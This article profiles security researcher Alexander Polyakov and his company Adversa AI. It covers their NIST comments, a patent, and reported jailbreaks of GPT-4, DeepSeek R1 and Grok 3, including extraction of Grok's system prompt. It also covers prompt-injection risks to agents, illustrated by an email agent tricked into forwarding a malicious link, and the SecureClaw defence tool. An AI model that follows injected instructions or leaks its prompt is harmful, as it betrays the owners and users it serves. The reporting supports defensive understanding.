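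In 2021 NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public what its planned AI Risk Management Framework should contain. Neelou and Polyakov (2021) replied on 14 September with *Comment on FR Doc # 2021-16176*. They argued that companies often mismanage AI risks because they don't know about them, and that NIST should make awareness training for everyone on an AI project an explicit prerequisite. They also wanted risk management to run from the first prototype to the maintenance of the finished system.

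Their most specific proposal concerned vocabulary. People used words such as "robust", "safe" and "fair" loosely, which made it hard to decide which team should deal with which risk. Neelou and Polyakov, in *Adversa's Comments for the NIST AI RMF*, suggested three groups:

| Group | When it applies | Qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Normal conditions | Robustness, accountability, transparency |
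| Resilient | Under attack | Security, privacy, safety |
| Responsible | Compliance with social norms | Fairness, ethics, sustainability |

The scheme is easy to remember, but safety does not fit it well. They defined safety as preventing any harm to living beings, and a self-driving car can injure someone without an attacker. Adversa later described the submission, a public comment, as one of its contributions to the framework, but submitting a comment does not show that NIST adopted the advice.

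### The patent

US patent 11,275,841 B2 lists Aleksandr Poliakov, another spelling of Polyakov's name, as the sole inventor. The application was filed on 9 September 2019, and the patent was granted on 15 March 2022. The record lists Adversa AI Ltd of Tel Aviv as the applicant, but if the company was founded in 2021, it must have taken over the application after the filing.

The patent covers a way of choosing defences. A defence that stops one attack may do nothing against another, and running every available defence would slow a system down. In *Combination of protection measures for artificial intelligence applications against artificial intelligence attacks*, Poliakov (2022) describes a program that tries combinations of at least two defences against at least two different attacks, then adjusts the AI model to include the combination that needs the least computing power. By the middle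 of 2022, when it announced that it had won an industry award, Adversa AI (2022) was advertising "patented technology" alongside risk training, automated attack tests and help with defences.

Adversa's website calls this the "World's first AI protection patent", but it was not the first application. The European Patent Office's *Securing Systems Employing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a patent on hardening AI systems against attacks with a priority date (the date that decides who came first) of 31 December 2018, more than eight months before Polyakov's application. The European grant came only in 2024, so this example does not rule out that Adversa's patent was the first to be granted. But Adversa offers no evidence that it was, and establishing this would take a search of earlier patents.

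### How Polyakov explains the change

In 2021 Polyakov and Neelou argued that AI would be the next focus for security specialists, who had concentrated on networks in the 1990s, individual computers in the 2000s and applications in the 2010s. By this reasoning, a specialist in business applications who moved to AI was following the attackers. The argument also suited Adversa AI's commercial interests, since the company sold AI security.

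The 2022 Success Pitchers summary puts more weight on the harm attacks could do. One of Polyakov's examples there was an attacker getting past an AI-driven security tool, the kind of product ERPScan had launched five years earlier. In October 2023 he told the website SafetyDetectives that he started the company because society was relying more on AI and AI had weaknesses. He said in the interview, which Adversa AI (2023) summarised, that Adversa began as a research lab and only later sold products. The dates support this. Neelou said in April 2021 that their survey of the research had begun more than a year before, and Polyakov was giving talks under the Adversa name in 2020.

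His accounts are less consistent about when he entered the field. The May 2021 slides list six years in AI, which puts his start in 2015, when ERPScan would have begun developing its detection platform. Most of that early work used AI for security, and the first dated sign of his interest in attacks on AI is the July 2018 paper count. The biography for his online course is vaguer, with "over 15 years' practical experience in AI cybersecurity and other different fields".

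None of these explanations includes the sanctions. His interest in machine learning was at least two years old when the sanctions were imposed, so they cannot have started it. But they cut ERPScan off from American customers, which would have given him a strong reason to look for a new business.

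## Adversa AI and Polyakov's public roles, 2023 to 2026

Adversa AI's early research mostly concerned attacks on image recognition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could try to make an AI system misbehave by typing to it, and Polyakov became one of the people reporters asked to explain the results.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its developer meant it to refuse. Looking for jailbreaks is part of AI red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find and report its failures. The work resembles the penetration tests Polyakov did at the start of his career, but the repairs are harder. SAP could remove a flaw by correcting a settings file, but a language model has no single faulty line to correct, so its developer has to retrain it or filter its inputs and outputs. Even then, a differently worded attack may still get through.

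### A regular source for reporters

In 2023 Adversa reported that it had got GPT-4 to produce phishing emails and offensive text that OpenAI's filters should have stopped. TechCrunch covered the result, and Adversa AI's home page still quoted the article in May 2025. According to PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot*, which credited Wired with spotting the research, a single prompt worked on every chatbot Adversa tried. Polyakov predicted in Wired that criminals would turn such "toy" examples into real attacks that would be very hard to detect. According to Adversa AI, in April 2023 he joined a panel on ChatGPT and security held by the Singapore chapter of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers.

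The home page also quoted Fortune, Forbes and MIT Technology Review. Adversa chose the quotes, which are good evidence that reporters found Polyakov useful, but not that any reporter repeated his tests.

Polyakov's best-known comment, that "every model can be broken" given enough effort, concerned a test that Adversa did not run. On 31 January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts (Fortune, 2025). In *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, Futurism's Victor Tangermann repeated the comment, which Polyakov had made to Wired, and added that Adversa had also found R1 easy to jailbreak.

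Adversa tested Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Find Elon Musk’s New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking* that three of Adversa's four techniques worked on Grok 3 and all four worked on R1, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted all four. Adversa also obtained Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Polyakov considered this a different level of risk because it would help attackers plan. He said, "Seems like all these new models are racing for speed over security."

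Four techniques are enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but too few to rank models. The results for Grok 3 and R1 differed by one technique, and a fifth might have worked on the models that resisted the first four. Other laboratories have reached similar conclusions about DeepSeek. Researchers at FAR.AI found in 2026 that even low-skill attackers nearly always got past the safeguards of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Pelrine, in *Security Stress Test*).

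In August 2026 Adversa reported another flaw in Grok that could let malicious web content make the chatbot leak a user's private data. xAI had not yet fixed it, according to *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The entry classes the flaw as an incident with "actual and ongoing" harm, but it describes only the researchers' discovery and no attack on real users. An AI system wrote the summary and the classification, and the OECD does not present them as its official view.

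### Whether anyone can make a model secure

In his article on attacks, written before he founded Adversa, Polyakov doubted that anyone would find a universal defence. In February 2026 he told customers that "no one in the industry can fully prevent" prompt injection.

Prompt injection matters most for AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools as well as produce text. An agent receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the two. Polyakov gave Futurism the example of an agent that answers email. An attacker sends a message instructing the agent to forward a malicious link to every security chief in the owner's address book, and a vulnerable agent does so. The attack resembles server-side request forgery, which Polyakov had studied in SAP software, because both let an outsider without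 access give orders to a machine that has it.

Anton Chuvakin, the host of Google's security podcast, asked Polyakov whether his clients were making truly new mistakes or "old mistakes in new clothing" (Cloud Security Podcast by Google). Adversa's report on AI security incidents, announced on 31 July 2025, suggests both. Attackers could now do damage with ordinary sentences. Adversa AI (2025) attributed 35% of incidents to simple prompts, some of which cost the victims more than $100,000. But it traced most breaches to improper validation, gaps in infrastructure and a lack of human oversight, all of which an ERPScan tester would have recognised. Companies that add defences only against prompts will therefore remain exposed.

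The report covered 17 cases, including failures at Amazon Q and Asana AI. If the percentages refer to these cases, 35% means six. Adversa's announcement applied the figure to "all real-world AI security incidents", but 17 hand-picked cases cannot support that claim. Its claim that incidents had doubled since 2024 is also weak, because the count depends on how many victims go public and how hard people look for incidents. Still, the evidence of real attacks was better than in Adversa's 2021 report, and Polyakov's 2023 prediction that jailbreaks would lead to real crime had proved reasonably accurate.

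His main advice to companies is to test all the time: "If you're not continuously red-teaming your AI, you're already compromised." He also told Fortune that most engineers working on AI do not understand the new kinds of attack, an argument for training that he and Neelou had made to NIST in 2021. Adversa had a commercial interest in the advice to test, since it sold continuous red teaming. The advice is also hard to square with his view that every model can be broken. If he is right, a clean result, like a failed penetration test, mostly reflects how much effort the tester spent.

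Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the DEF CON hacker conference, went further and called red teaming "B.S." He argued that a small team, even at Microsoft or NIST, will always miss some way of using a model. He proposed shared systems for reporting and fixing AI flaws, like those that ordinary software has had for decades. No public database of language-model vulnerabilities existed at the time (Goldman (2025), in *AI security risks are in the spotlight*). Polyakov largely agrees about the problem. He said in December 2025 that AI systems fail in ways "teams can't predict manually", but he concluded that the testing should be automated. Automation allows far more attempts, though it does not guarantee that they include the right kind, and it can be combined with shared reporting.

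Other researchers would rather redesign agents than keep testing them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies designs to ten kinds of agent to limit what a successful prompt injection can do while keeping the agent useful. An email agent built this way might draft replies freely but be unable to send one to a new address until its owner approves. The developer Simon Willison highlighted the paper's premise that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences both depend on current language models. Polyakov had said much the same about prompt injection. The designs limit an agent's freedom to act, which a company that bought the agent to save work may not want to give up. By 2026 Adversa was also moving towards limits on what agents can do.

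### From testing models to controlling agents

In mid-2025 Adversa was selling automated red teaming for chatbots, agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools. In a 1 December 2025 release, Adversa AI (2025) still described its product as continuous testing. By November 2026 the main product was a "Coding Agent Security Platform", and red teaming had become a service customers could order separately.

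Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex write and run software. This involves reading files, executing commands and installing other people's code, often on a computer that holds passwords. At the time of the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers disclosed critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that could let attackers steal credentials or run their own programs (Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*). A red team looks for such flaws before an attacker does, while Adversa's platform monitors the agent as it runs and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous.

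It judges actions in sequence. A coding agent may have a legitimate reason to open a file of passwords, such as running a test, or to send data to an unfamiliar website. Either step alone could pass, but the first followed by the second looks like theft. ERPScan's 2017 platform had used a similar idea. However, rules strict enough to stop every theft will also interrupt legitimate work.

According to Adversa AI, the platform comes with more than 300 rules, and its first deployment "stopped a real attack in week one". The company names neither the customer nor the attack. A statement from the customer and a count of the harmless actions the platform blocked that week would help readers assess the claim.

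### SecureClaw

On 15 February 2026, Adversa AI released SecureClaw, a free, open-source security tool for OpenClaw, a popular platform for AI agents that can use their owner's files, passwords and online accounts. In the company's announcement, Polyakov said that many owners were enthusiasts with no security at all, so a simple message could extract their access keys.

SecureClaw has two parts. A plugin, written in ordinary program code, checks the installation for faults such as network ports left open to strangers, and corrects some of them. A "skill", a set of written instructions, tells the agent to distrust suspicious requests and to ask for approval before risky actions. In Help Net Security's *SecureClaw*, Polyakov said that most competing tools consisted only of a skill. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who can inject text can tell the agent to ignore the skill's instructions,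 but cannot override the plugin's code that way.

He was proudest of the skill's brevity, about 1,150 tokens (the word fragments that models process). He argued that long security instructions fail because the model loses track of them during a long conversation, they take up space it needs for its task, and they make every exchange slower and more expensive. The argument is sensible, but he gave no measurements of how often agents followed the short version.

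SecureClaw changed quickly. Its announcement listed 51 checks and 12 behavioural rules, while Help Net Security counted 55 and 15. On its page for version 2.0, *SECURECLAW SECURITY Plugin for OpenCLAW v2.0*, Adversa AI claims that the tool covers every known OpenClaw incident. The company marks most threats there as "covered" but prompt injection only as "hardened", which fits Polyakov's view that nobody can fully prevent it. He also told Help Net Security that the company planned to red team SecureClaw rigorously but had not yet done so. At that point, users had a published design and a plausible argument for it, but no results from the kind of testing Adversa recommends to others.

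### From chief executive to chief technology officer

Adversa presented Polyakov as chief executive in February 2025. A release of 1 December 2025 called him only "Co-Founder", and a post of 6 January 2026 called him "founder". The SecureClaw announcement of 15 February 2026 called him chief technology officer, so the change came at some point in the preceding twelve months. None of these documents explains it. By November 2026 the company listed Daniel Rubinstein as chief executive and credited him with four start-ups in ten years. He is responsible for sales strategy, partnerships and product direction.

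The company's "About us" page lists angel investors and advisers, including Michael Coates, a former chairman of OWASP, but not how much the company has raised. One start-up database lists $10 million in total funding and 18 employees. It dates the seed round to November 2024 in one place and February 2026 in another, with different investors for each, so it may have merged two rounds or misdated one.

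Adversa also claims that its team needs less than four hours "to break any frontier model". The company does not define "break", which could mean anything from getting one mildly improper answer to getting dependable help with a serious crime. It also does not name the models or describe its method. Researchers often get past safeguards, so the claim is not absurd, but a buyer can learn very little from it. To check it, an outsider would need the missing details and a record of failed attempts, and would have to repeat the test on models that Adversa had not chosen.

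Adversa AI says it beat more than 40 start-ups in the Cloud Security Alliance's 2025 Pitchapalooza contest, judged by a panel that included security executives from BlackRock and a United Nations computing centre. The company called this "validation" of its platform, but the judges were assessing a pitch, and without the Alliance's criteria and scores it is unclear whether they also examined the product. In January 2026 Adversa AI announced that a community called AI Security Hub had named Polyakov one of its top ten "thought leaders" for 2025. The significance of that award also depends on how the winners were selected.

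### Roles in CoSAI, OWASP and the IEEE

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that publishes free guidance on protecting AI systems. Polyakov sits on its Project Governing Board with representatives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoSAI's *Leadership Team*. He joined in February 2025, when Adversa became a sponsor (Adversa AI, 2025), and Adversa still described the appointment as recent eleven months later. His seat is connected to the sponsorship, which entitles an organisation to representation on the board according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, so it is not evidence that his peers chose him for his expertise.

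The company also states that Polyakov co-leads CoSAI's workstream on agents, which develops secure designs for them. CoSAI's project page names the chairs of its board and its technical committee but not the workstream leaders, so this role remains unconfirmed. His contribution is also hard to establish, because CoSAI (2026), in its review of its second year, lists guidance on MCP, agents' identities and responding to AI incidents but credits no individual. The workstream's meeting minutes or its papers' author lists would be the places to check.

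Polyakov, who once led OWASP's EAS-SEC project, is also involved in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Security teams already use a standard score, CVSS, to decide which software flaws to fix first. AIVSS adds factors specific to AI agents, such as how much an agent can do without human approval. It also describes ten core risks, including tool misuse and corruption of an agent's memory. Such a scale would meet a small part of Cattell's demand for shared ways of handling AI flaws.

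OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool* lists Polyakov among about 50 founding members, still with the title of chief executive. Adversa calls him a "core team member", which suggests a larger role than OWASP's own record currently supports. In *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, project leader Ken Huang names four co-leads and dozens of contributors and reviewers for version 0.5. They include Eugene Neelou, Polyakov's original co-founder at Adversa, but not Polyakov. He may have done more on later versions.

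The evidence is thinnest for his role in the IEEE, an international engineers' association with many local chapters and specialist groups. Adversa calls him "Vice Chair of Cyber for the IEEE AI chapter", while his CoSAI biography lists him as "vice chair at IEEE AI Cybersecurity group". Neither specifies which chapter or group this is, what it does or what he has done for it, and only a roster from the IEEE could confirm the post. The CoSAI biography also credits him with finding over 300 vulnerabilities, about three times the figure in his RSA Conference biography, and repeats the claim that his course on securing AI was the first of its kind.
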